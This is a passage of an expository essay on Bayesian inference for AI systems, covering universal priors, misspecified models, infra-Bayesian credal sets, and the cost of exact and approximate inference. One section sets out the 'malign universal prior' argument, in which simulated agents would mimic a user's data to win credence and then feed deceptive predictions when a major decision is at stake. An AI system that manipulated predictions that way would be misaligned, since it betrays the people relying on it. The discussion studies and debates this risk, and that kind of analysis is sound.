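Sterkenburg replies that the convergence proof needs only that every computable process has some weight above zero, so the convergence doesn't come from the preference for simplicity. A particular 1,000-bit program could have more weight than a 4-bit one, and the mixture would still converge for every computable process. He also shows that each universal prior has equivalent definitions that don't mention program length.

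Simplicity affects how fast an agent learns. The bound on total squared error is about 1.4 for a 4-bit process and 347 for a 1,000-bit one. But this helps only if the processes an agent meets tend to be simple in its machine's language, which is close to what Occam's razor was supposed to justify. Every prior also favours simplicity in some language, because more probable hypotheses can be given shorter codes. A hypothesis with a weight of 1/8 could have a three-bit code, and one with a weight of 1/1,024 a ten-bit code.

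### Convergence or computability

Supporters of the universal prior answer the objection about machines by saying that different universal priors converge, and the objection about computability by saying that the prior can be approximated. The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that they can't use both replies, a dilemma that Sterkenburg also discusses. Universal priors converge because each gives some weight to everything the others do. But Putnam's argument shows that every computable prior gives zero probability to some computable string. Two approximations may rule out different strings, so they may not converge.

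For example, suppose one system uses Laplace's rule and another splits its credence equally between Laplace's rule and "alternate 0 and 1". On the string 010101…, the second soon predicts each bit with near certainty, while the first never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. Their predictions never converge, however much of the string they see. These systems are much simpler than any serious approximation, but larger ones can disagree in the same way.

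A supporter of the universal prior could say that it is still the agent's real prior and that the approximations only estimate it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have a prior it can't compute, since everything it does depends on calculations that finish. Designers could instead accept only approximations that all rule out the same strings. That would restore convergence, but it would also build in an assumption about which patterns never occur, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. The dilemma matters less to a designer who already accepts that every prior contains them.

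### Could simulated reasoners influence the predictions?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised a stranger objection in a 2016 blog post, which *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses. Some short programs simulate universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings could evolve in some of those universes. Suppose these beings care about other universes and realize that someone in one of them may be using the universal prior to make important decisions. They could produce output that matches that person's data, so that the program simulating them gains credence, and then change the output when a major decision depends on it. Mark Xu argues in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that many programs contain agents with preferences, and that these agents would try to influence the prior and succeed.

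The argument depends on how the length of such a program compares with that of an honest one. An honest program must specify the laws of physics, the starting state of the universe and where in it to find the person's sensor. The manipulative program must specify another universe and where in it to find a simulation of that sensor. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* quotes a reply by the computer engineer Wei Dai, who argues that the two lengths could be similar because the beings and their technology would arise from the simple laws without any extra code. The beings could also run a trillion simulations. Each would be a separate hypothesis, and since a trillion is about 2⁴⁰, their combined weight would offset 40 extra bits in each description.

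*Changing my mind* is by a former sceptic who now sees no obvious logical flaw in the argument that the universal prior is malign. The prior gives no special weight to programs whose data come from a computer or a brain, so a program that simply simulates our world needs extra bits to pick out the sensor from all the dust clouds and stars. Beings in another universe who simulate only decision makers can do without many of those bits. But the argument works only if their universe is simple, produces intelligent life fairly early and has enormous computing power, and if the beings care about influencing people they can never meet. The post tentatively concludes that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

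The discussion of *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises an efficiency problem. The beings live inside one of the programs that the prior runs, but they have to predict what a user of the whole prior will see. They would need a way to understand the prior that takes much less computation than running it. A commenter replied that problems often have both fast and slow solutions, so such a method would not be surprising.

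The convergence theorem limits how many times a manipulative program can mislead the mixture, but it does not settle the dispute. A bound of 347 still allows hundreds of completely wrong predictions, and manipulators would save those for important moments.

### What approximations have achieved

The most direct approximation includes only programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a fixed number of steps. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* says that a version of the error bound still holds, but only relative to predictors that fit within both limits. Another commenter objects that a time limit would exclude any full simulation of our universe, so the programs that did well would be shortcuts with no guarantee of good behaviour elsewhere. The computation required also grows quickly with the length limit. There are about 10³⁰ programs of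 100 bits, the length of only about a dozen typed characters.

Researchers have therefore used smaller hypothesis classes. In 2011 Joel Veness and colleagues introduced MC-AIXI-CTW, an agent that replaces the set of all programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. Smaller trees get more weight, and an efficient algorithm computes the mixture exactly. The agent plans by sampling possible futures instead of considering them all. It learned tic-tac-toe and a three-card version of poker by trial and error, and made progress on a small Pac-Man game in which it could see only part of the maze. Its hypothesis class excludes any pattern that depends on events further back than its trees reach.

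In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues instead trained neural networks to predict the output of random programs run on universal machines with limited time and memory. A network that did this perfectly would imitate a time-limited universal prior without running the programs itself. Larger networks generally predicted better, and some of what they learned carried over to other kinds of sequence. The experiments support the idea that training can replace part of the search through programs, but the convergence theorem does not apply to the trained networks.

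Ordinary networks may also be biased towards simple functions before any training. As Sterkenburg describes, Mingard and colleagues (2025) measured how often random parameter settings make a network compute each yes-or-no function. Functions that a standard compression algorithm can describe briefly came up far more often, roughly in line with 2 to the minus their compressed length. Mingard and colleagues saw a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg thinks the comparison adds little, because this compression algorithm is one of many and each favours different patterns. He would rather find out which kinds of data suit this bias.

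## What happens when none of the hypotheses is true?

The universal prior gives weight to every computable process, but a machine that has to finish its calculations uses a smaller hypothesis class, which may not contain the truth. If it doesn't, statisticians call the model misspecified. Conditionalization still produces a posterior, and the formula includes no check for misspecification.

### When the truth is in the class

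In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about the "merging of opinions". Let P be the process that generates the data and Q an agent's prior over everything it might observe. Suppose that every event with a positive probability under P also has a positive probability under Q, a condition that mathematicians call absolute continuity. Then, as the data x accumulate,

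the largest difference |Q(E | x) − P(E | x)| over all events E → 0,

with probability 1 under P. An agent meets the condition whenever its prior gives the true process some weight, even one in a billion. Solomonoff's bound concerned the next bit, but here E can be a statement about the whole future. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the theorem to the claim that all ravens are black. The agent's credence in the claim approaches the true probability, although no finite number of ravens could prove it.

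A uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads does not satisfy absolute continuity. If the true chance is 0.7, the share of heads is certain to converge to 0.7, but the uniform prior gives that event probability zero. The agent's prediction for the next toss still converges to 0.7, but its probabilities for events in the infinite future never merge with the true ones. A weaker condition would not help much, since *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging.

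*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) describes the condition as restrictive and proves a betting version of the result. Two forecasters whose predictions converge may still both be wrong, but if their predictions fail to converge, a bettor who follows an explicit strategy can discredit at least one of them by winning bets against that forecaster's predictions.

Merging applies only to an agent's predictions about what happens under the policy it follows, so it does not fix a dogmatic prior like the one that can trap AIXI.

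### The closest wrong hypothesis

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that when none of the hypotheses is true and the data are independent draws from a fixed process, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses closest to that process. The closest hypotheses are those with the lowest average penalty of −log₂ p, the same penalty used in the proof of Solomonoff's bound.

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 20% of the time, and gives each a credence of 0.5. The coin is fair. The 70% hypothesis has an average penalty of 1.13 bits per toss and the 20% hypothesis 1.32, so the 70% hypothesis is closer to the truth. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds in its favour are (0.7 × 0.3)⁵⁰ to (0.2 × 0.8)⁵⁰, or about 800,000 to 1. The agent is now almost certain that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, which is false,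 and more tosses will make it more certain.

The closest hypothesis may also be the wrong one to act on. Suppose an agent is offered a bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $1.50 on tails. If it believes the 70% hypothesis, it expects to gain 25 cents and accepts, but on a fair coin it loses 25 cents on average. If it believed the 20% hypothesis, which is further from the truth, it would refuse.

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never settle. For example, an agent may consider only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds for 60% by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The difference between the number of heads and tails swings without limit in both directions, so the agent repeatedly becomes nearly certain of one hypothesis and then the other.

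Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen describe a worse failure in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014). They fitted standard linear models, which assume the same amount of noise everywhere, to simulated data in which the noise varied from point to point. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and more complicated models. This happened because an average of bad models can give the data a higher probability than the best single model does. In the coin example, a mixture with 40% of its weight on the 20% hypothesis and 60% on the 70% hypothesis predicts heads with probability exactly 0.5, although both hypotheses are wrong.

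One repair is a tempered update, which raises each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. Smaller values of η make the agent learn more slowly from each observation. The SafeBayesian method uses the data to choose the η for which hypotheses drawn from the posterior best predict the next observation. In simulations, it chose small values when the ordinary posterior started to go wrong, and predictions improved.

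Tempering doesn't supply the missing hypothesis. With η fixed at 0.1, the odds after 100 tosses in the first coin example are about 4 to 1 instead of 800,000 to 1. They still reach 800,000 to 1 after 1,000 tosses. A tempering agent also violates conditionalization, so a bookmaker who knew its plan could use the Lewis and Teller bets against it.

### A coin that never settles

Berk's result requires a stable process. Brittany Gelb's 2025 introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes a coin that gives 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, and so on. An agent that assumes the coin has a fixed unknown bias and starts from a uniform prior predicts each toss with Laplace's rule.

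| Tosses so far | Heads | Tails | Probability of the side that just came up | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | 2 tails |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3/5 = 0.600 | 4 heads |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 6/9 ≈ 0.667 | 8 tails |
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 11/17 ≈ 0.647 | 16 heads |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | 22/33 ≈ 0.667 | 32 tails |
| 63 | 21 | 42 | 43/65 ≈ 0.662 | 64 heads |

At the end of each run, the agent gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that never occurs in the next run. It then corrects itself, but each correction takes twice as long as the one before. In the first ten runs (1,023 tosses), it favours the wrong side 341 times, whereas someone who always guessed "the same as last time" would be wrong 9 times.

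Laplace's rule at least settles at 1/2 on a coin that strictly alternates, but it never settles on the doubling coin, because the share of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Tempering doesn't help here either. It shrinks the counts of heads and tails by the same factor, so the agent still gives a probability of about 2/3 to the wrong side at the end of each long run.

### Rejecting the model

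A statistician would quickly notice the problem. The standard check is to compare some feature of the real data with the same feature in data the fitted model could easily have produced. The first 31 tosses contain 21 heads and 10 tails in five runs. If the coin had a fixed bias, every order of those results would be equally probable, and only about one order in 16,000 has five runs or fewer. The statistician would reject the model and look for one in which each toss can depend on earlier tosses.

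Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that this step isn't conditionalization. The posterior compares hypotheses inside the model, and their credences add up to 1 however badly they all fit the data. Gelman and Shalizi conclude that the most successful Bayesian statistics resembles the method of conjecture and refutation, in which scientists deduce predictions from a model and discard the model if the predictions fail. They also think the opposite view has done harm, because it encouraged researchers to compare models without checking them, and because some theorists actively discouraged checks. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) calls Gelman's position "falsificationist Bayesianism" and traces it partly to Karl Popper, the philosopher who held that science advances by trying to refute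 its theories.

A stricter Bayesian could answer that the statistician had a larger model in mind all along, with perhaps 99% credence in a fixed bias and 1% in some kind of memory. Conditionalizing on the data within that model would also lead the statistician to reject the fixed bias. This answer fits if the statistician had thought of memory beforehand. But counting runs can reveal that something is wrong before anyone has a specific alternative, which is when a check is most useful.

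An autonomous system would need something to do the statistician's part. The obvious candidate, a monitor that compares the system's average penalty with the penalty its model predicts, can be misleading on the doubling coin. At the end of each long run, the average penalty is about 0.92 bits per toss, slightly better than the 0.97 bits the model predicted. The choice of feature matters, because the fault shows up in the number of runs but not in the number of heads. The system could check many features automatically, but it would then have to allow for coincidences, as it does when it tries many theories.

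Rejecting the model leaves the system without one. A statistician can stop work while thinking of a new one, but a machine running a boiler has to keep acting. Designers could give the machine a fixed safe routine for such moments, provided they know in advance what will be safe.

### Beliefs that leave part of the world open

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, and Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, proposed a different response, called infra-Bayesianism, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). They start from the premise that an agent's hypotheses normally don't include the true one. An agent has to calculate what an exact hypothesis predicts in order to use it, so it can't hold an exact hypothesis about a world that takes more computation than the agent has. Gelb calls this problem irreflexivity. She quotes Kosoy's remark on AXRP (2021), a podcast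 about AI safety research, that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity."

A reader of Gelb's post doubted that a learner always needs to compute its hypotheses. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of n points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is linked or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both sizes are extremely hard to compute for large networks. But a learner that submits a network with every possible link gets n in one case and 1 in the other, so it can identify the function without being able to compute it. Kosoy replied that such cases are rare and contrived. She found it extremely implausible that designers could specify a hypothesis class that is feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe.

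The alternative is a hypothesis that describes only part of the world. For the doubling coin, one such hypothesis is "the coin changes sides at most ten times in the first 1,023 tosses, at moments that nobody can predict". It is true, although it leaves out the doubling rule. An agent that believed it could bet $1 at even odds on each toss after the first, always choosing the side that came up last. It would lose at most ten of the 1,022 bets and end at least $1,002 ahead.

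In mathematical form, a partial hypothesis is a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced the term, and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory around such sets. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, uses the rule

choose the action a that maximizes the minimum, over all distributions ν in the set, of the expected reward of a under ν.

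She applies it to another of Ellsberg's problems. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people value a $100 bet on either colour less if the ball comes from the second urn. If their credal set allows any probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case value of a bet on the second urn is $40 for either colour, compared with $50 for the first urn.

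The set should be convex, meaning it includes every mixture of its members, because adding mixtures never changes the worst case. But choosing at random can improve the worst case. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on wins with probability 1/2 whatever the second urn contains, so the bet is worth $50 again.

### The Omega bet

Gelb uses a bet to argue that an agent needs credal sets. Omega, a very good predictor, has two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is yes with probability 1/2. Omega picks one question to ask Bob, who can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse. He wins $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if he is wrong.

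Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no influence on the true answer. Whichever question he hears, at least one of the two bets must then have a probability of 1/2 or more, so he expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05. He always bets. But Omega knows the answers and can predict what Bob would say to each question. The probability that Bob would be right about both is 1/4, and in all other cases Omega asks a question that he will get wrong. His average result is

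1/4 × 1.10 − 3/4 × 1 = −$0.475.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian. Her credal set contains a distribution for every way Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. For each pair of bets, there is a distribution in the set under which Omega asks about her mistakes, so the worst-case value of betting is −$0.475. Refusing is worth zero under every distribution, so she refuses.

Gelb calls Bob's loss a Dutch book, but it is weaker than the Dutch books used to defend the probability axioms. Bob wins one round in four, and Omega knows the answers. Almost anyone who knew them could win money from Bob.

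Bob can also avoid the loss without a credal set. He could compare whole policies, such as "yes to both", instead of choosing an answer after he hears the question, and model Omega as predicting his policy before choosing the question. Every fixed policy that bets on either question then has a negative expected value, so he refuses to bet. Gelb says that Bob can avoid the loss by dropping his assumption about causes, but only by accepting an odd causal structure. The structure would be odd if Bob had to think that saying "yes" changes the true answer, but he only has to think that his policy affects which question he gets, which it does, because Omega bases the question on its prediction.

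A less sophisticated Bob could just track his results. He needs to win 47.6% of his bets to break even. If he starts with a uniform prior over his chance of winning, he bets in the first round, but after one loss he puts that chance at 1/3 and stops. With a coin that Omega can't predict, Bob or Ingrid could answer at random, be right half the time and gain an average of 5 cents a round.

A Bayesian therefore loses on this bet if he leaves Omega's predictions out of his model. Ingrid's advantage is that she doesn't have to know how Omega chooses questions. But if Omega picks them at random, each round she refuses costs her 5 cents.

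### Updating a credal set

An agent with a credal set could update by conditionalizing every distribution in it, but this can make the agent abandon its plans. For example, the urn described earlier has 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent gets $1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or blue and gets $1 if the bet is right.

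Before the draw, a plan to bet on blue pays out on blue or yellow, which is exactly 60 balls in 90, so it is worth 2/3 of a dollar. A plan to bet on red pays out on red or yellow, which might be only 30 balls in 90, so its worst-case value is 1/3 of a dollar. The agent therefore plans to bet on blue. It then learns that the ball isn't yellow and conditionalizes each distribution on that fact. The worst-case value is now 1/3 for red, if there are no yellow balls, and zero for blue, if there are no blue balls, so the agent switches to red.

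Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, explain how the infra-Bayesian update avoids this. For each distribution, the agent keeps the original probabilities of the possibilities that remain, without rescaling them. It also keeps an offset, equal to the expected reward from the possibilities that it has ruled out. If a fraction β of the balls are blue, the offset is 2/3 − β, since yellow would have paid $1. The two bets are then worth

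blue: β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3

red: 1/3 + (2/3 − β) = 1 − β, which is 1/3 at worst.

The agent keeps to its plan. When the set contains a single distribution, the offset adds the same amount to every option, so the agent makes the same choices as it would under ordinary conditionalization. The full theory replaces credal sets with infradistributions, Kosoy and Appel's term for sets of these pairs.

### The price of caution

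Choosing for the worst case can reduce an agent's reward when the world is safe. Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple problems and tested it on two levers, one that gave a reward 70% of the time and another that did so 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also had a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which lever was better, but did not assign a probability to whether its world was risky. Regret is the expected reward of the best policy for the true world minus the agent's expected reward.

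| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with 0.99 credence in a risky world | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian with 0.01 credence in a risky world | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian with 0.01 credence in a risky world | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that the Bayesian with the wrong prior suffered. But in mostly safe worlds its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's, because it kept avoiding the better lever. The comparison also depends on how wrong the Bayesian's prior was, since a cautious prior would have given much the same protection. The reported regrets imply that the bad lever caused a catastrophe on about one pull in a hundred. At that rate, a Bayesian that knew which lever paid out more often would avoid that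 lever if it assigned more than a 4% probability to being in a risky world.

In another test by Aryal and colleagues, the left lever's chance of paying out could be anything from 30% to 70% at each step, and the right lever's anything from 40% to 80%. The agent always pulls the right lever, however often the left one would have paid. They argue that this is correct when an adversary might be setting the chances, but acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would make the same choice.

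Very wide credal sets can prevent learning altogether. Rinard makes this objection in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* to the view that someone with no evidence about a claim should have credences spread from 0 to 1. Suppose a credal set for a coin includes, for every number of tails, a prior equivalent to having already seen that many. After 300 heads in 400 tosses, the prior equivalent to a million tails still gives heads a chance of about 0.0003. However many heads come up, some prior in the set will still give heads a chance that low.

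Engineers can avoid this by building the set from the data. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) uses relative likelihood, which keeps every hypothesis whose likelihood is at least a set fraction of the best one's. If that fraction is one tenth, the method keeps every chance of heads from 0.46 to 1 after three heads in three tosses, but only those from about 0.70 to 0.80 after 300 heads in 400 tosses. The interval would also shrink on the doubling coin, even though every fixed chance of heads is wrong there.

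Another option is to change the decision rule. Under minimax regret, which Savage discussed in 1951, an agent minimizes its largest possible shortfall from the best available action. If one option pays 0.40 for certain and another pays between 0.39 and 0.90, an agent that maximizes its worst-case payoff takes the certain 0.40 to avoid a possible loss of 0.01, while an agent using minimax regret takes the other. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) finds that an agent using a worst-case model typically doesn't learn, because it assumes that each signal is as uninformative as it could be. In the paper's model, minimax regret avoids this.

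### What a learner can guarantee

Kosoy answers the charge of excessive caution by arguing that an infra-Bayesian agent can consider many partial hypotheses and learn which of them hold, rather than put everything it doubts into one enormous credal set. In her example, an agent controls the traffic lights in a neighbourhood whose residents drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The average total number of trips is steady, so the agent can learn it. How the trips divide depends on the weather, the films and the traffic lights themselves, so each hypothesis leaves the division open. The agent tries to do as well as the best light settings would do under the worst division that the true hypothesis allows.

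Kosoy proved in 2024 that for certain problems of this kind, total regret against that standard grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret is about 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001. However, that standard is weaker than the usual one for learning against an adversary, which is the best fixed action in hindsight and could be much better than the worst case.

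*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) improved the bound and extended the theory to multi-step tasks that restart after each attempt. Appel and Kosoy also point out that several partial hypotheses can be true at once. An agent with low regret on all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. So if a city's drivers are more predictable than the worst case, traffic improves, provided that the agent's class includes a hypothesis that describes the regularity. Because the tasks restart, an early mistake can't ruin every later attempt, as it could in the trap worlds.

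Some readers suspect that partial hypotheses would also have to be impossibly detailed before an agent could act well on them. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives examples in which hypotheses with little detail are still useful. The laws of physics and a car's design limit how fast it can accelerate from rest, whatever the driver does, and the syntax of a programming language limits which symbol can come next. In the paper's setting, the learner predicts a set of outcomes. It makes a mistake if the set omits the real outcome or includes one that the true hypothesis rules out. Kosoy proves that, up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case number of mistakes over N predictions is constant, grows as √N or grows in proportion to N, depending on the hypothesis class.

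All these results still assume that some hypothesis in the class is true. This assumption is much easier to satisfy when a hypothesis can make no claims about most of the world. The hypothesis "anything can happen" is always true, but it guarantees nothing useful. An agent could also still rely on a false hypothesis, such as a limit on how cars move that ignores icy roads. For a designer, allowing partial descriptions is an improvement over the traditional requirement of one complete and correct description, although someone or something still has to propose good ones.

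The learners that achieve these guarantees also have to be efficient enough to run. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient learner for a special case in which the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball and the reward is linear. The learner keeps a region of possible average outcomes and picks the action with the best worst case within that region. It repeats the action and averages the outcomes. If the average falls far enough outside the region, the learner enlarges the region and chooses again. The region starts small, so the learner's worst-case estimates are optimistic at first and become more cautious only when the evidence requires it. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound that grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved it to about √T.

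Small changes to the problem make it intractable. If the outcomes form a simplex, the many-dimensional version of a triangle, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. This is true even when the agent knows the true hypothesis and only has to find its best action. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best action is easy but learning the hypothesis is hard.

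## How much of the calculation can a real machine do?

Ordinary conditionalization can be intractable too. Suppose the factory system tracks 30 yes-or-no facts about a boiler, such as whether the pump is faulty and whether the alarm is sounding. A full joint distribution gives a probability to every combination of answers so, like Davis's general model, it needs 2³⁰ − 1 numbers, or about a billion. To conditionalize on the alarm sounding, the system would have to go through the whole list, delete the combinations in which the alarm is silent and rescale the rest. With 60 facts, the list has more than a billion billion entries.

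### Bayesian networks

In the 1980s Pearl developed Bayesian networks, which shorten the list by assuming that many of the facts are independent. A Bayesian network is a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. The variables with arrows pointing to a variable are called its parents. For each variable, the designer supplies its probability given every combination of its parents' values.

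Suppose a pump fault or a valve fault can cause low pressure, which can set off the alarm. A full joint distribution over these four variables needs 15 numbers. The network needs eight: one for each fault, four for low pressure and two for the alarm. Eight are enough only if the faults are independent and affect the alarm only through the pressure. If each of the boiler's 30 variables has at most three parents, the network needs at most 30 × 2³ = 240 numbers.

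Networks also handle the interactions that the confidence factors Jaynes criticized could not. Suppose a pump fault and a valve fault are independent, each has a probability of 0.1, either one is certain to cause low pressure, and nothing else can cause it. Low pressure then raises the probability of a pump fault to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53. Finding a valve fault returns it to 0.1, because the valve fault already explains the low pressure.

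But a false assumption of independence can do harm. If a power cut can both stop the pump and silence the alarm, this network will overstate how strongly a silent alarm indicates a working pump.

### Exact and approximate answers are both hard

A model with a short description can still require a long calculation. To find the probability of a pump fault given the alarm, a program has to add up the probabilities of every combination of values the unobserved variables could take. If the variables form a chain, the program can sum over them one at a time, and the work grows only in proportion to the chain's length. In a densely connected network, the intermediate tables can become enormous.

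In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, because a network can encode a logic puzzle. The network has a coin toss for each true-or-false unknown, a node for each condition the unknowns must meet, and a final node that is true only if every condition holds. The final node has a probability above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a method that was fast on every network would also solve every such puzzle quickly. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (2022) explains that the worst-case time is exponential in the size of the network, although some classes of network are easier. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that finding only the single most probable combination of values is also hard in general, even when the network's description is short.

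Approximating the answer can also be hard. A program can simulate the boiler 10,000 times, from causes to effects, and count how often the pump fails. But to estimate the probability of a pump fault given an unusual set of readings, it has to discard every simulation that doesn't match them. If the readings have a probability of one in a million, it will usually have no simulations left. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too. A program that always answers 0.5 is guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true conditional probability, and no known fast method can guarantee an answer within 0.49 on every network.

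*Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* concludes that the only solution is to simplify the problem. These results describe the worst case. An engineer who builds a network for one boiler can often keep it simple, but a general system has less control over which problems it has to solve.

### Sampling

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, draws samples from the posterior without calculating the total probability of the evidence, which is usually the part that takes the most computation. For example, with a uniform prior and the coin that landed heads in all three tosses, each possible chance of heads θ has a weight of θ³. The program starts at some value, such as 0.8, and proposes a random change that is as likely to be up as down. If the new value has more weight, the program moves there. If it has less, the program moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the weights. For a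 proposed move from 0.8 to 0.6, that probability is 0.216/0.512, or about 0.42. If the program doesn't move, it counts the old value again.

In the long run, the share of time the program spends near each value matches the posterior, and the average of the values approaches Laplace's answer of 4/5. The total probability of the evidence cancels out of every ratio.

Small random steps are slow when there are millions of unknowns. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) instead simulates a particle sliding over a landscape in which more probable settings lie lower, and uses its later positions as proposals. According to *Bayesian Deep Learning for Partial Differential Equation Parameter Discovery* (2021), HMC accepts proposals more often than other MCMC methods do.

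Nobody can be sure how long an MCMC method must run before its samples represent the posterior accurately. If the posterior has two separate peaks, the program may sample only one of them. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, acknowledge that there is no general way to ensure that an MCMC method has converged, because most of the posterior may lie in a region it has never visited.

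### Variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into one of optimization. The program chooses a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and looks for the member q that is closest to the posterior. It usually measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q log(q / p),

where p is the posterior. The program can't calculate this directly, because it doesn't know p. But minimizing it gives the same q as maximizing

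(average log-likelihood under q) − KL(q ‖ prior),

and the program can calculate both of these terms or estimate them.

This is often much faster than MCMC, but the answer can be wrong however long the program runs. Suppose the posterior is split equally between two similar narrow peaks, one around −1 and one around +1. A single bell curve that covers only the first peak has a KL divergence of only one bit, because the measure gives little weight to regions that q leaves out. The program would then report that the quantity is almost certainly near −1, when it is equally likely to be near +1.

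### Training a network to imitate the calculation

MCMC and variational inference have to start again with each new dataset. Prior-data fitted networks, or PFNs, do most of the work once, in advance. *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced them, and the procedure has four steps:

1. A programmer writes a simulator that draws a random hypothesis from the prior and generates a dataset from it.
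2. A neural network sees most of the dataset and predicts an answer that the trainer has held back. If it gives the correct answer a probability of q, it pays a penalty of −log q.
3. The trainer repeats this with a huge number of simulated datasets and adjusts the network to reduce its average penalty.
4. A user gives the finished network a real dataset and a question. One pass through the network produces a prediction, and the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, don't change.

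For example, suppose the simulator picks a coin's chance of heads uniformly and tosses the coin four times. Among the simulations that start with three heads, the fourth toss is heads 4/5 of the time, so predicting 0.8 gives the lowest average penalty. A network that learns this well will approximate Laplace's rule without calculating a posterior. In general, as *ZEUS* (2025) explains, minimizing the average penalty is equivalent to minimizing the expected KL divergence between the true posterior prediction and the network's. Grau-Moya and colleagues used the same principle to train networks on the output of random programs.

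*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* reports approximating two standard kinds of Bayesian model orders of magnitude faster than MCMC or variational inference. The accuracy depends on the problem. *Universal priors* (2026) tested a network on simple mixtures of two, five or ten possible priors, for which the exact answer is easy to calculate, and found that the network's answers were very close to the exact ones. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) also found good approximations, but they got worse with more dimensions or more components in the prior.

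The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which fills in a missing column of a table, such as whether each patient has a disease. Its developers generate the training tables from random networks of causes and effects. *TabClustPFN* (2026) reports about 130 million of these simulated datasets. The table shows how TabPFN's limits have grown, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) and the developers' report on the latest version, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

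| Version | Year | Most rows | Most features (input columns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

TabPFN-3 can handle up to 200 features in a table with a million rows, and more if the table has fewer rows.

For decades, the standard method for such tables was gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. *TabPFN-3* (2026) says that TabPFN v2 was the first model of its kind to beat carefully tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that version 2.5 beat XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, run with its default settings, on every classification dataset with up to 10,000 rows and 500 features, and on 87% of larger ones. Version 2.5 also matched the accuracy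 of AutoGluon, which spent four hours tuning a combination of models that included TabPFN v2. Version 3.5 ranks first on the TabArena benchmark, according to its developers. NVIDIA (2026), a competitor, announced a model on 29 September that it says sets a new frontier for accuracy and efficiency.

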